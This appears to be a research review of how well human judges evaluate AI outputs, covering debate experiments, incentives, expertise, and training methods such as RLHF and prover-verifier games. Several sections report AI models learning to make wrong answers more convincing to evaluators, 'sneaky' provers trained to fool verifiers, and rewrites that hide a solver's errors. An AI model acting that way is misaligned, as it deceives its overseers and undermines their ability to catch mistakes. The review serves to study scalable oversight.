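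The gain on the same question is significant (p = .028). Of the 54 judges who began with the false statement, 19 changed their minds, compared with 4 of the 38 who began with the true one. The two groups would have switched at similar rates if people had just guessed again, so the debates evidently pushed them towards the truth. With a single adviser, people switched about equally in both directions, yet their confidence rose by 16 points.

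Even so, the judges were not very accurate by the end. They started below 50%, apparently because many of the false statements sounded plausible, and finished with 53 right out of 92. Random guessing would do at least that well about 9% of the time.

The related question is a better test of understanding because the debate doesn't state the answer to it. A judge can't answer it just by remembering which side won, and has to work out what the winning case implies about something new. This resembles the transfer test for the class-average trace.

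Carro and colleagues' figures don't establish that the benefit of debate transferred, though they say it appeared to. The rise from 50.6% to 58.4% compares answers to different questions, and the later ones may have been easier. The researchers therefore tested only whether the final 58.4% was better than guessing, and got p = 1.0 after correcting for the number of tests. The experiment is too small to tell a useful degree of transfer from none. The correction is strict and the 95% interval for final accuracy runs from 49% to 67%, so the p-value doesn't prove that nothing transferred.

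The researchers also point out that judges were about as accurate on the related question as on the one they had read about. But the interval for that difference runs from 15 points in one direction to 13 in the other, so the true difference could be sizable.

There is another problem that a larger sample would not fix. In the examples that Carro and colleagues publish, the true general belief is always that the technology exists or that scientists have made the discovery, and the false one is the opposite. A reader who learned only that Concorde carried passengers from the debate about supersonic aircraft could choose the commercial flight in the question about the accident without understanding why the US ban mattered. Someone who always picked the statement that implied more technical progress would do very well in both rounds.

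The results by initial belief fit this kind of learning. Judges who had the right general belief were no better on the related question than on the first one (70.7% against 73.2%). Those with the wrong general belief went from 31.3% to 47.9%, about what guessing would give. The debates may have made these judges doubt a false belief without giving them much to replace it.

To show that judges can apply an argument to new questions, researchers would need related questions whose answers depend on the reasoning and not only on whether the technology exists. They would also need a control group that answered those questions without reading a debate.

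In another part of the study, judges discussed the question in small groups after reading a debate. Their accuracy was 63.0% before the discussions and 62.2% after them. Someone who understands why one side is right should be able to explain it to the others, so we might expect discussion to raise accuracy. The result gives no sign that the judges who were right had reasons that convinced the others, though the discussions lasted only three to ten minutes, which may have been too short.

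### Confident judges who were wrong

A second study from October 2026, *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), was less encouraging. In it, 369 people each read one AI debate about a detective story and decided which of two suspects was guilty. In most debates, one side used a rhetorical technique that the researchers had chosen to exploit a known bias. This moved verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points on average, whether or not its suspect was guilty.

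High confidence did not predict accuracy. Of the 369 judges, 107 rated their confidence at 6 or 7 out of 7, and fewer than half of them picked the culprit. By contrast, Khan and colleagues found that judges who read a finished debate and were at least 75% confident were right 94% of the time. Carro and colleagues also found that more confident judges were more often right.

The rhetorical techniques probably don't explain most of this difference, because judges were right about 51% of the time even in the debates without them. These mysteries were hard to solve from the transcripts. Khan and colleagues' judges could rely on verified quotations from a story, and an honest debater with a good quotation is hard to rebut. In a detective puzzle, both sides mostly offer interpretations of the same facts. Confidence may track accuracy only where the transcript contains something a judge can recognise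 as decisive.

Judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues attribute this gap to speaking order. It could also reflect differences in the stories' difficulty, because there were only four stories and each was always argued in the same order. Among judges who explained their verdicts, accuracy ranged from 29% on one story to 72% on another. Testing each story in both orders would separate the two explanations.

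Judges could also notice a rhetorical technique without working out what the evidence implied. Of the 88 judges who correctly named the side that used one, 48% believed that side, compared with 63% of other judges. They were no better at finding the culprit, because the technique supported the true accusation as often as the false one.

Liu and colleagues invited judges to give their reasons and sorted 242 of the replies by type. Judges who relied mainly on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for everyone else. In a story about a stolen necklace, the key clue was a set of heel marks. Of the 34 judges who cited physical evidence, 29 found the culprit, but only 4 of the 16 who cited something else did. Several of those 16 noticed that a colonel had large pockets and concluded that he could have hidden the necklace in them.

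This is some of the best evidence on why judges side with one debater, and it reflects poorly on the judges. They based their verdict mainly on a contradiction in someone's account in only 9 of the 242 replies, and gave a hunch or no reason in 17. In 46, they were looking for clues that weren't in the story.

But the categories record the type of reason a judge gave, not its quality, and judges who cited physical evidence didn't always do better. In a story about a missing student, they did slightly worse than the rest. Only two of the four stories had more than a few answers citing physical evidence, so the overall gap between 77% and 46% partly reflects which stories were easy.

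### What a test of the judges would need

To check that people had read the material, Carro and colleagues asked about an uncontroversial detail of the topic, and Liu and colleagues asked what had happened in the story. One correct answer to the story question was "A valuable necklace went missing." Someone who gives that answer has read the first few lines but might not be able to state either side's case.

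A judge who reaches the correct verdict may have followed a sound argument, relied on a single quotation or a fact they already knew, been swayed by the opponent's failure to reply, or guessed. To distinguish these cases, researchers could ask judges, before they choose a side, to state each side's strongest point and the main claim the debaters disagree about. Scorers who don't know the verdicts could then check the answers against the transcript. This would also identify judges who understood both cases but chose wrongly because the honest debater left out the best evidence.

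Researchers could run a harder test by changing the transcripts, keeping the winning side's quotations and conclusion but replacing its central inference with an invalid one. Judges who had followed the argument should become less confident, while those who had relied on the quotations would hardly notice. Another group could see only the quotations, as Khan and colleagues' AI judges did. If they chose the right answer as often as judges who read the full debate, the arguments would have added nothing to the judges' accuracy.

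Experiments on the original protocol would need to score the judge's ruling separately from the judge's understanding of the argument. In the debate about classes of 20 and 30 pupils, the judge's task is to confirm that 30 times 80 is 2,400. The researchers could then ask the judge for the overall average of three new classes of different sizes. A judge who got the first right and the second wrong would have done everything the protocol requires without understanding why the answer was 76.

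## Do expertise and payment for accuracy change the result?

Most of the judges in these experiments were students or crowd workers with only a few dollars at stake. Specialists with more at stake might do better. But expertise can mean knowing the subject, having practice in judging arguments or being used to AI tools, and these may help in different ways or not at all. Paying for accuracy can make judges try harder, but that helps only if they can reach the right verdict with more effort.

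### Knowing the subject

The evidence is strongest for an effect of subject knowledge. Research mathematicians reliably rejected flawed proofs that first-year students rejected only about half the time, and Weisberg's neuroscience experts were not misled by irrelevant brain science. In the entrance-exam study by Palod and colleagues, participants said how well they knew each problem before they saw the AI's answer. The table gives the accuracy of their verdicts by familiarity.

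| Shown with the answer | "I know it" | "I might solve it with more time" | "I cannot solve it" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80.0% | 47.4% | 46.7% |
| Full trace | 63.6% | 61.7% | 58.9% |
| Summary | 79.2% | 51.8% | 57.0% |
| Explanation for the answer | 76.9% | 61.0% | 51.2% |
| Two-sided explanation | 61.5% | 64.0% | 56.7% |

When participants saw only the answer, those who said they knew the problem were more than 30 percentage points more accurate than the others. Someone who has their own answer can compare it with the model's. No kind of explanation raised the others' accuracy by more than 17 points. The advantage of those who said they knew the problem nearly vanished among people who read full traces or two-sided explanations, perhaps because these gave them reasons to doubt their own answers.

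But the "I know it" groups are small, and people presumably claimed to know the easier problems, which would explain some of their advantage.

Bad advice can mislead physicians despite their expertise. *AI Consilium* (2026), a paper on AI second opinions in medicine, describes a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate. Visual explanations of the recommendations did not remove the effect.

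The same paper describes trials in which physicians used a language model. In one by Goh and colleagues, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well on its own. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, AI did improve physicians' diagnoses, but physicians with AI were not clearly better than the AI alone. Physicians who could reliably tell the model's good advice from bad should have done better than the model, because they could have kept the good advice and corrected the rest. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), another study of physicians, found both effects.

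Pathologists did better in a crossover trial that compared their diagnoses with and without AI help. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports that the AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations, and that adopting its wrong answer caused harm, on a strict definition, in 12 of those 120. That is 0.2% of all observations but 10% of those in which the AI was wrong. The 10% rate is still fairly low, and it is more relevant to anyone who relies on pathologists to catch the AI's errors.

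These trials mostly concern diagnoses and recommendations, so they can't show how well physicians find a bad step in a long argument. *Do I Trust the AI?* (2026) comes closer, since it asked physicians about the clinical reasoning of language models. When they were sceptical, it was often because they couldn't see how the model had obtained the evidence for its diagnosis. In one case, the model suggested a large infusion of fluid for a patient with acute kidney injury after heart failure. A layperson might find this sensible, but a physician knows that extra fluid can overload a weak heart.

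### Practice in judging arguments

If judging arguments is a general skill, people with experience of debates should be better at it whatever the subject. Liu and colleagues tested this in their experiment with detective stories. Participants rated how much experience they had of judging debates and of taking part in them, and how familiar they were with detective stories and puzzles and with the rhetorical technique one of the debaters used.

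None of these was associated with higher accuracy. People who said they were very familiar with detective stories picked the culprit 42% of the time, compared with 58% for those who said they were not. The difference was barely significant (p = 0.048), and the researchers tested several such relationships, so it is weak evidence that mystery fans are worse judges, but it does make a large benefit from familiarity unlikely.

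Knowing about a rhetorical technique didn't help people resist it either. Judges who were more familiar with a technique were just as likely to side with the debater who used it (odds ratio 1.00, 95% interval 0.87 to 1.14). One reason may be that people struggle to recognise such techniques in use. Judges reported noticing biased argument in 55% of the debates that contained one of the techniques and in 49% of those that did not.

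Courtroom judges have far more practice, but Liu and colleagues cite research in which these judges too were swayed by irrelevant starting figures and made errors in statistical reasoning. Experience in court may still help with other parts of judging an argument, such as noticing that a witness has changed their story.

### Familiarity with AI

In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy and colleagues asked participants about their education and their use of AI. Participants with a STEM background identified the sentence that had influenced the model's next one 28% of the time, compared with 30% for those without one. Accuracy was 29% among participants who had seen reasoning traces before and 30% among those who hadn't. How often participants used AI made no detectable difference.

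These results don't rule out a benefit from real expertise. Everyone in the study had at least a bachelor's degree, and only 12 of the 80 participants had never seen a reasoning trace. Scores were also so close to guessing that there was little variation for experience to explain. If everyone had the same ability, luck alone would produce a standard deviation of about 6 percentage points, and the actual figure was 8.6. Using a chatbot every day also doesn't teach anyone what happens when a sentence is removed from its reasoning. An engineer whose job involves running such deletions might do better, but Levy and colleagues did not test these engineers separately.

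Experience with AI seemed to matter more in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025). Participants read data about 15 university students and predicted which would drop out. After each prediction, they saw an AI's suggestion and could change their answer. The AI was right about 11 of the 15 students. Some participants also saw how much each fact had counted towards the suggestion, shown as text, a bar chart or highlighting in the data table.

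When participants were initially right and the AI was wrong, the text explanations misled people new to AI in 73.3% of cases and experienced users in 36.9%. But experienced users were also less likely to accept good advice. When they were initially wrong and the AI was right, they changed their answer in 51.1% of cases after reading a text explanation, compared with 76.7% for people new to AI.

These rates give a d′ of about 0.11 for the newcomers and 0.36 for the experienced users, and a c of −0.68 and +0.15 respectively. So both groups were poor at telling good suggestions from bad, and they differed mainly in that the newcomers were much more willing to accept suggestions of either kind. The gap in d′ might be real, but Spillner and colleagues present these comparisons as descriptive and exploratory.

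Experienced users lost their advantage when the same information was shown in bar charts. They switched to the AI's answer in 59.0% of cases when it was wrong and 53.0% when it was right. This fits Ehsan and colleagues' finding that people with an AI background also put unwarranted faith in numerical explanations. Experienced users may have learned to distrust fluent text but not charts.

### How good are people's reports of their own expertise?

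Most of these comparisons rely on self-reports, which are a poor measure of what people know. People overestimate how well they understand zips and toilets, and they probably make similar mistakes about their experience with arguments or AI. They also use rating scales differently. A person who reads a detective novel every month might choose 4 out of 7 because they know real enthusiasts, while someone who has watched one television series might choose 6. If the ratings are this noisy, researchers can miss a real benefit of expertise.

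The questions can also fail to measure the relevant skill. People who enjoy detective stories aren't necessarily good at solving them, and a degree in biology is little help with a trace about fractions. In Levy and colleagues' study, even participants' predictions of their own scores were unrelated to their actual scores.

A short test beforehand would measure expertise better. Palod and colleagues partly did this by asking people who claimed to know an answer to write it down before seeing the model's. Splitting the results by whether that answer was correct would separate people who knew the subject from people who only thought they did.

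### When is checking worth the effort?

Even a judge who could find an error may not look for it. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that people weigh the benefit of checking an AI's answer against the effort, though not necessarily consciously. On this view, people who accept a wrong answer are often making a reasonable choice about how to spend their time.

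A simple formula shows how this works for a judge who will accept the AI's answer unless a check persuades them not to. Checking pays if

B × [q × r − (1 − q) × f] > w × t

Here B is the bonus for a correct verdict and q is the chance that the AI is wrong. A judge who checks has a chance r of catching a wrong answer and a chance f of rejecting a right one. The cost of checking is the time it takes, t, multiplied by the value of the judge's time, w.

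Vasconcelos and colleagues used an AI that was wrong 20% of the time and paid a basic rate of $4 for 20 minutes, or 20 cents a minute. Suppose a judge can check perfectly, so r is 1 and f is 0. With a 50-cent bonus, checking earns an average of 0.50 × 0.2 = 10 cents, so it is worth spending up to 30 seconds on. With a one-cent bonus, it is worth just over half a second.

A less able judge might catch half of the wrong answers and reject 15% of the right ones. The term in square brackets is then 0.2 × 0.5 − 0.8 × 0.15 = −0.02, so checking loses money even if it takes no time. A bigger bonus for correct verdicts increases the loss, so this judge does best to accept every answer, however large the bonus.

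Readers of the full traces in the entrance-exam study were in a similar position. They caught about 45% of the wrong answers and rejected 24% of the right ones. At those rates, judging each answer produces more correct verdicts than approving every answer only if the model is wrong more than about 35% of the time. Half of the answers in the study were wrong, so judging them was worthwhile, but it wouldn't be with a model that is right 90% of the time.

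The formula counts effort only as time, although a minute of dull work is harder on people than a minute of pleasant work, and it assumes that judges know the error rate. It also treats every mistake as equally bad. If approving a wrong answer could kill a patient, even a poor judge may have good reason to check.

### Mazes and money

To test their account, Vasconcelos and colleagues gave people mazes with four possible exits. An AI suggested an exit and, for some participants, drew its path. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall, so people could find the mistake by following the path without solving the maze. The researchers measured overreliance, the share of wrong suggestions that people accepted.

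- In the first experiment, people without a drawn path relied on wrong suggestions more often in medium mazes than in easy ones. Drawing the path reduced overreliance in the hardest mazes but made no clear difference in the other two.
- In the second, some participants got the path as written directions, such as "left, up, right". These were much harder to check, and people accepted more wrong suggestions than with a drawn path. The directions were no better than having no explanation.
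- In the third, a path turned blue once it had crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw these paths accepted a wrong suggestion.
- In the fourth, participants earned one cent per correct maze in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other. Overreliance was lower with the larger bonus.
- In the fifth, people chose between less help for more money and more help for less. They valued a drawn path at about two cents more per maze than written directions.

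The fourth experiment also compared the drawn path with no explanation. The path's estimated effect was more than twice that of the fifty-fold increase in the bonus (2.47 against 0.93). The two figures come from separate statistical models, so the ratio is only a rough guide, but it suggests that making a check easier can have a larger effect than paying people more to do it.

The maze results are good evidence that overreliance is not a fixed weakness. They are weaker evidence about AI reasoning in words, because a false step in a proof is not as easy to see as a line that goes through a wall. A written trace is more like the list of directions, which people have to map back onto the problem. The bonus results also cover only wrong suggestions, so we can't tell whether a larger bonus made people better at telling right suggestions from wrong ones or more suspicious of every suggestion.

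Spillner and colleagues found similar signs that people save their effort. Participants spent about half as long on the AI's suggestion when it agreed with their first choice. The researchers hid an instruction in one explanation to test attention, and 87% of participants missed it. The AI had agreed with the first choice of every one of them, so they had little reason to read on. They were about as accurate overall as people who did the task in a laboratory, which suggests they were not just clicking through.

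### What did experimenters pay for?

| Study | Payment | How to earn more |
|---|---|---|
| Palod and colleagues | $3, plus 25 cents for each of 8 correct verdicts | Approve right answers and reject wrong ones |
| Liu and colleagues | $4.50, plus 50 cents for picking the culprit | Pick the right side, for any reason |
| Levy and colleagues | About £11, plus £2 for the top half and a further £3 for the top quarter | Score higher than other participants |
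| Vasconcelos and colleagues, fourth experiment | 1 or 50 cents per correct maze | Find the right exit, with or without checking the AI |
| Spillner and colleagues | Payment for taking part | No stated bonus for accuracy |

Most of the bonuses were too small to make hard work worthwhile. In the entrance-exam study, someone who approved every answer would earn a bonus of $1.00, and a perfect judge would earn $2.00. Trace readers were more accurate on average than people who saw only the answer, but this earned them only about 13 cents more for a session of roughly 20 minutes. In the detective study, a judge who guessed would earn 25 cents on average, and one who knew the answer for certain would earn 50 cents. Liu and colleagues had planned a larger bonus but reduced it because of their budget.

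The mix of right and wrong answers also affects what a bonus rewards. Approving everything earned half of the available bonus in the entrance-exam study. In the maze experiments, accepting every suggestion would earn about 80% of the bonus. Researchers who want judges to look for errors therefore need to include plenty of errors or pay extra for catching them. But paying extra for every rejection would also reward judges for rejecting correct reasoning.

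Payment by rank gives people a reason to try as long as they think they can beat the others. But when most people score close to chance, as in Levy and colleagues' study, many of the prizes depend on luck. Payment by rank also gives participants no reason to report their confidence honestly, unlike the scoring rule in Michael and colleagues' debates.

None of these payments directly rewards comprehension. A judge in the detective study earned the same 50 cents for a correct answer whether they worked out what the heel marks meant or guessed. Researchers could instead pay judges for naming the faulty step or solving a new problem of the same kind. They would have to decide in advance what counts as a correct answer, which is easy for a planted error but harder for an argument with disputed gaps.

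### Which mistakes can effort prevent?

More effort can prevent mistakes that people make by skipping a check they could have done. Someone who missed an instruction in the middle of an explanation could have read it, and a maze solver could have followed the path to the wall. Some judges of the debates about stories stopped early and answered wrongly, but might have answered correctly if they had continued. A bonus for accuracy could help in all these cases, as could a layout that makes the check quicker.

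Payment for accuracy is less likely to help people who don't know what to look for. Levy and colleagues offered a bonus, but participants who took longer over a question were no more accurate. People may spend longer on questions they find hard, so this is an imperfect test of whether extra effort helps. Randomly assigning people to different bonuses would test this more clearly. If larger bonuses made people spend longer on the task but didn't change their d′, they would need knowledge or better information rather than more motivation.

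High stakes don't remove the problem among professionals either. Vasconcelos and colleagues cite surveys that put medicine's diagnostic error rate at around 10% to 15% and attribute three quarters of those errors to cognitive factors. Physicians have strong reasons to get a diagnosis right, and they know far more than most judges in these experiments. Some of their errors may come from haste, and more time could reduce those. Others may come from settling on a wrong diagnosis too early, since a physician who is sure of a diagnosis sees no reason to check it.

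Spotting the false rule in the class-average trace takes both effort and knowledge. A bonus might persuade a judge who knows how to work out a combined average to test the rule on classes of 20 and 30 pupils, which would take under a minute. A judge who doesn't know how would first have to learn that the larger class counts for more.

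## What happens when models are trained to win approval or to be easy to check?

A judge's mistakes have longer-lasting effects when developers train a model on the judge's verdicts. In RLHF, the model learns to produce more of whatever judges approved, including wrong answers that looked right to them. Some researchers therefore train models to write solutions that are easy to check, using a small AI model as the checker instead of people.

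### Three ways to win more approval

Let q be the share of a model's answers that are correct. H and F are again the shares of correct and incorrect answers that judges approve. The share of all answers that judges approve is then

A = qH + (1 − q)F

Training on approval rewards any change that raises A. The model can get more answers right, present its right answers more clearly, or make its wrong answers more convincing. In the invented example below, judges initially approve 60 of 100 answers, and each of these changes raises that to 68.

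| | Correct answers | H | F | Answers approved | Wrong answers approved | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 60 | 20 | 1.09 |
| More answers are right | 70 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 68 | 12 | 1.09 |
| Right answers are clearer | 50 | 0.96 | 0.40 | 68 | 20 | 2.00 |
| Wrong answers are more convincing | 50 | 0.80 | 0.56 | 68 | 28 | 0.69 |

A developer who sees only the approval rate can't tell which of these changes has happened.

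Under this formula, replacing a wrong answer with a right one raises the expected number of approvals by H − F, which is 0.4 at the start of this example. If judges approved right and wrong answers equally often, the gain would be zero, and the model could win more approval only by being more convincing.

### Ten minutes for a program, three for a passage

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested which of these changes training produces. They describe their work as the first systematic study of the problem. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five experienced readers, who could see the passage, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a model's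 program was correct, and could run it on their own test cases.

These evaluators were probably better than typical crowd workers. After a trial round, the researchers dropped candidates who were careless or agreed blindly with the model, and they paid more for correct verdicts. But the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens and would take perhaps 15 minutes to read properly, so evaluators in the reading task had to search for the relevant part.

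For the reading task, Wen and colleagues trained models with two rewards. A task-specific reward predicted people's verdicts on similar answers and arguments. A general reward predicted votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare replies from two models. For programming, they had too few human verdicts to build a task-specific reward the same way, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests for each problem. This imitated the evaluators, who mostly relied on a few simple tests, and it agreed with the evaluators' verdicts almost as well as the evaluators agreed with one another.

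| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval rate | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Evaluators' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrongful approval rate | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |
| Extra wrong outputs approved, per 100 (calculated) | +11 | +8 | +14 |
| Extra right outputs approved, per 100 (calculated) | −5 | +1 | 0 |

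The models' correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. The wrongful approval rates come from questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

The last two rows assume that correctness didn't change. Every extra approval raises the approval rate, but it raises the evaluators' error rate if the output is wrong and lowers it if the output is right. Comparing the two changes shows that almost all the extra approvals went to wrong outputs. If evaluators had only become more generous, they would have approved more right outputs too, so they had become worse at telling right from wrong. With the task-specific reward, their verdicts were wrong more than half the time.

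Evaluators used the full three minutes on passages both before and after the model's training, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so laziness doesn't explain the result. Between 71% and 90% of the evaluators, depending on the setting, made more errors after the training, so a few gullible people didn't cause it either.

In an appendix, Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for true correctness instead and tested 160 of the 250 questions. Correctness improved, approval rose only slightly or even fell, and wrongful approval rose much less than before. In the reading task, evaluators often chose "unsure" because the model had learned to pick better answers but was not rewarded for arguing for them better. The comparison suggests that flaws in the approval-based reward, rather than reinforcement learning itself, made wrong outputs more convincing.

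### A model that could not see the passage

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) reports problems with the original training set-up. The code cut each passage short before giving it to the model, and in about 86% to 88% of cases the remaining text didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward models saw the question, the two answers and the argument, but none of the passage.

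A model in this position can hardly become more accurate, so it can win approval only by arguing better. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the original training with the general reward, the model ended up answering with the same letter about 98% of the time.

They then gave the model and the general reward model the full passage, replaced Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1, and made some smaller changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they cut the passages again and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell while the reward rose. The missing text therefore explains why the model couldn't improve, but the older model or some other feature of the original set-up must have contributed to the decline.

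Wen and colleagues replied that they limited the information deliberately and that doing so was realistic. This is a fair defence of the reward model, because people who rate long documents often can't check them. But it only weakly justifies hiding the passage from the model that has to answer, which a developer would normally want to avoid.

Chandna and colleagues re-ran only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human evaluation. The programming results have a similar but milder weakness, since the code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions. The evidence that people approved more of the trained models' wrong outputs still stands, but we can infer little from it about how often ordinary training has this effect. The risk is probably greatest on questions that the model can't answer or that judges can't check, because correctness then adds little to the reward.

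Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. Consistent with this, *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that after RLHF, more than 80% of a model's responses got the top satisfaction rating, an increase of 48%, while several kinds of misleading language became more common in a test set about a marketplace. Counts of misleading language don't measure how many readers would have approved a wrong answer, so this study can't replace a repeat of the human evaluation.

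### Correct solutions that are hard to check

Rewarding only correct answers avoids the incentive to mislead but can make a model's reasoning harder for people to check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, trained OpenAI models on school mathematics with a reward that depended only on the final answer, not on whether the working was readable. The models became accurate, but their solutions no longer looked much like human ones, and people with limited time found them difficult to evaluate.

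To counter this, the researchers trained a larger model, the prover, against a smaller one, the verifier, in repeated rounds:

1. The verifier learns to predict whether a solution is correct, using solutions from earlier rounds.
2. The prover learns to play two roles. In the helpful role, it earns reward for correct solutions that the verifier finds convincing. In the sneaky role, it earns reward for incorrect solutions that the verifier finds convincing.
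3. The verifier trains again with the new solutions included, and the next round begins.

The aim is a prover and verifier with two properties, which real models can only approximate. Completeness means that the helpful prover's solutions are always correct and the verifier always accepts them. Soundness means that the verifier rejects every incorrect solution that any prover of the same kind could write. Such a verifier would have an H of 1 and an F of 0, even against a prover trained to raise F.

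The theory behind the game requires a correct solution in the helpful role to always earn more than an incorrect one, however convincing the incorrect one is. The model therefore can't gain by making its mistakes persuasive, as it can when it is rewarded for judges' approval. But someone has to know the right answers during training. Kirchner and colleagues had them for school mathematics, but developers won't have them for the questions on which they most need human judges' help.

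As training in the game went on, people with limited time judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and the sneaky prover's less accurately. Kirchner and colleagues see this as a sign that solutions legible to a small model are also legible to people.

That conclusion is reasonable for the helpful solutions, but the sneaky ones are a reason for caution. Kirchner and colleagues consider outputs legible if people accept them as correct and aren't fooled by similar-looking incorrect outputs. The sneaky solutions fooled people more often as training continued. The verifier could learn from these solutions in each round, but the method doesn't train people to resist them. A developer who releases only the helpful prover avoids most of this risk, provided the model stays in that role.

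People's accuracy on the helpful solutions is also an incomplete measure. The helpful prover got more problems right in later rounds, which alone raises the accuracy of a judge who approves most solutions. Separate approval rates for its right and wrong solutions would remove this doubt. Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy under time pressure is only one way to measure legibility. They also distinguish legibility from explaining how the model reasoned, so a solution could pass their test without giving anyone process understanding.

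The prover trained to be checkable solved fewer problems than the one trained only for correctness, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a "legibility tax". Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put the shares solved at about 60% and 80%. A developer who competes on accuracy therefore has a strong reason not to use the method.

### One model solves and another rewrites

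Kim and Lee propose to avoid the trade-off between correctness and checkability by dividing the work between two models. The solver is trained only for correctness. The translator must rewrite the solver's solution in a form that a small verifier can check, without changing the final answer. Kim and Lee also change the definition of completeness so that it requires the verifier to accept every correct solution but doesn't require every solution to be correct. They prove that, in an idealised version of the game, the stable outcomes are exactly those in which the translator keeps the solver's answers and the verifier judges the rewritten solutions reliably.

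In Kim and Lee's experiment on school mathematics, the solver got 57.0% of 1,024 test problems right, and the translated solutions were correct for 56.9%. A model trained with a method similar to Kirchner and colleagues' got 22.3% right. This comparison may overstate the new method's advantage, because the 22.3% model had to write its checkable solution without reasoning first, which Kim and Lee say could have caused much of the drop.

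Whether people can check the translations is unknown, because Kim and Lee ran no tests with human readers. They report only that the solutions generally became shorter and more structured. They call a translation "faithful" if it has the same final answer as the original, a much weaker requirement than reporting what influenced the model. The translation explains the solution after the fact, so a reader who understands it learns little about how the solver worked.

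A translator can also make the solver's mistakes harder to notice. Suppose the solver wrongly calculates an overall average of 75 for two classes of 20 and 30 pupils with averages of 70 and 80. The translator has to keep the 75, and the neatest argument for it is the false rule that the overall average is the average of the class averages. The solver's working might have contained a failed check or an unresolved doubt that would have warned a reader, and a tidy rewrite could remove it.

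In the formal version of the game, the translator gets a higher reward for making such a solution convincing. Kim and Lee acknowledge in their proof that the translator then plays the same role as one trained to deceive, and they rely on an ideal verifier to reject the result. In the experiment, they penalised unusually convincing translations of wrong solutions, which again required knowing the right answers.

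### Traces that help weaker models

Training ever stronger models mainly for correct answers can also make their reasoning harder to read, even if no one intends it. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) tested whether weaker models can use the reasoning traces of stronger ones. They collected 84,396 traces from 12 openly available models on competition mathematics, graduate-level science and law-school logic problems. They gave a small model the first few per cent of a trace, let it finish the problem, and repeated this with longer and longer portions. A trace's score is the small model's average accuracy over all these portions.

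This resembles a transfer test, but the small model could also succeed by copying an answer that appears early in the trace. When Roytburg and colleagues used only the part of each trace before the answer first appeared, they got a similar ranking of the 12 models.

More accurate models tended to write traces that were less useful to weaker models, with a correlation of −0.39. The most accurate model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, ranked 11th of 12 for usefulness. But Kimi-K2-Thinking and DeepSeek's R1, which ranked third and fourth for accuracy, ranked first and third for usefulness. The correlation between the 12 models' overall ranks on the two measures is only about −0.17, which can't be distinguished from zero with so few models. So the evidence doesn't show that better reasoning has to be harder to use.

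The experiment used only problems that all the stronger models had solved, so it measures how well a trace helps a weak reader reach a right answer, but not directly how well that reader would catch a wrong one. In a separate test, higher-scoring traces were somewhat easier for weak AI monitors to verify on mathematics and logic, but the advantage was less clear on factual questions.

Small models are also an uncertain substitute for people. Bhambri and colleagues found that R1's raw traces were among the best for training small models, although people rated them the hardest to follow. Repetition doesn't tire a model, and a model may recognise notation that most people have never seen, but a person may know enough about the subject to fill a gap that a small model can't.

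### What an AI grader's legibility score measures

Developers could ask an AI model to grade the legibility of reasoning traces directly. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) recommends that developers regularly publish such a score so that outsiders can see whether traces are drifting away from ordinary language. The model would rate each trace from 0 (unintelligible) to 4 (easy to follow), based on whether a person with the same language skills as the user could follow the reasoning without outside help. Researchers would first calibrate the model's scores against human ratings.

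This is worth tracking. Davies and Bearman describe an OpenAI report on misbehaving agents that printed plain-language "translations" beside the agents' reasoning, presumably because readers couldn't follow the original. An AI grader can read thousands of traces for each new model, which no panel of people could do. A sudden drop in its scores would be a useful warning.

Davies and Bearman say the score covers only readability, so the class-average trace would probably score 4 despite its false rule. They propose separate measures for whether a trace reflects the model's computation and whether monitors catch harmful behaviour. Readability and ease of monitoring can diverge. Google DeepMind, for example, describes the reasoning of its own Gemini 4 Argon as legible but harder to monitor than that of earlier models.

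The grader learns to predict how easy people find a text. A high score is therefore evidence that people would find a trace easy to read, but much weaker evidence that they would understand it well enough to judge it, because people's impressions of ease often poorly predict how they do when tested. If readers rate a smooth but incomplete argument highly, a perfectly calibrated grader will too.

Even close agreement with human ratings leaves the link to comprehension open. Suppose that, across a set of traces, the grader's scores have a correlation of a = 0.9 with people's ratings, and those ratings have a correlation of b = 0.3 with tested comprehension. The correlation between the grader's scores and comprehension can then lie anywhere in the range

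ab ± √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

which runs from about −0.15 to 0.69. The grader could be a fairly good guide to comprehension or slightly worse than useless, and its agreement with the ratings wouldn't reveal which.

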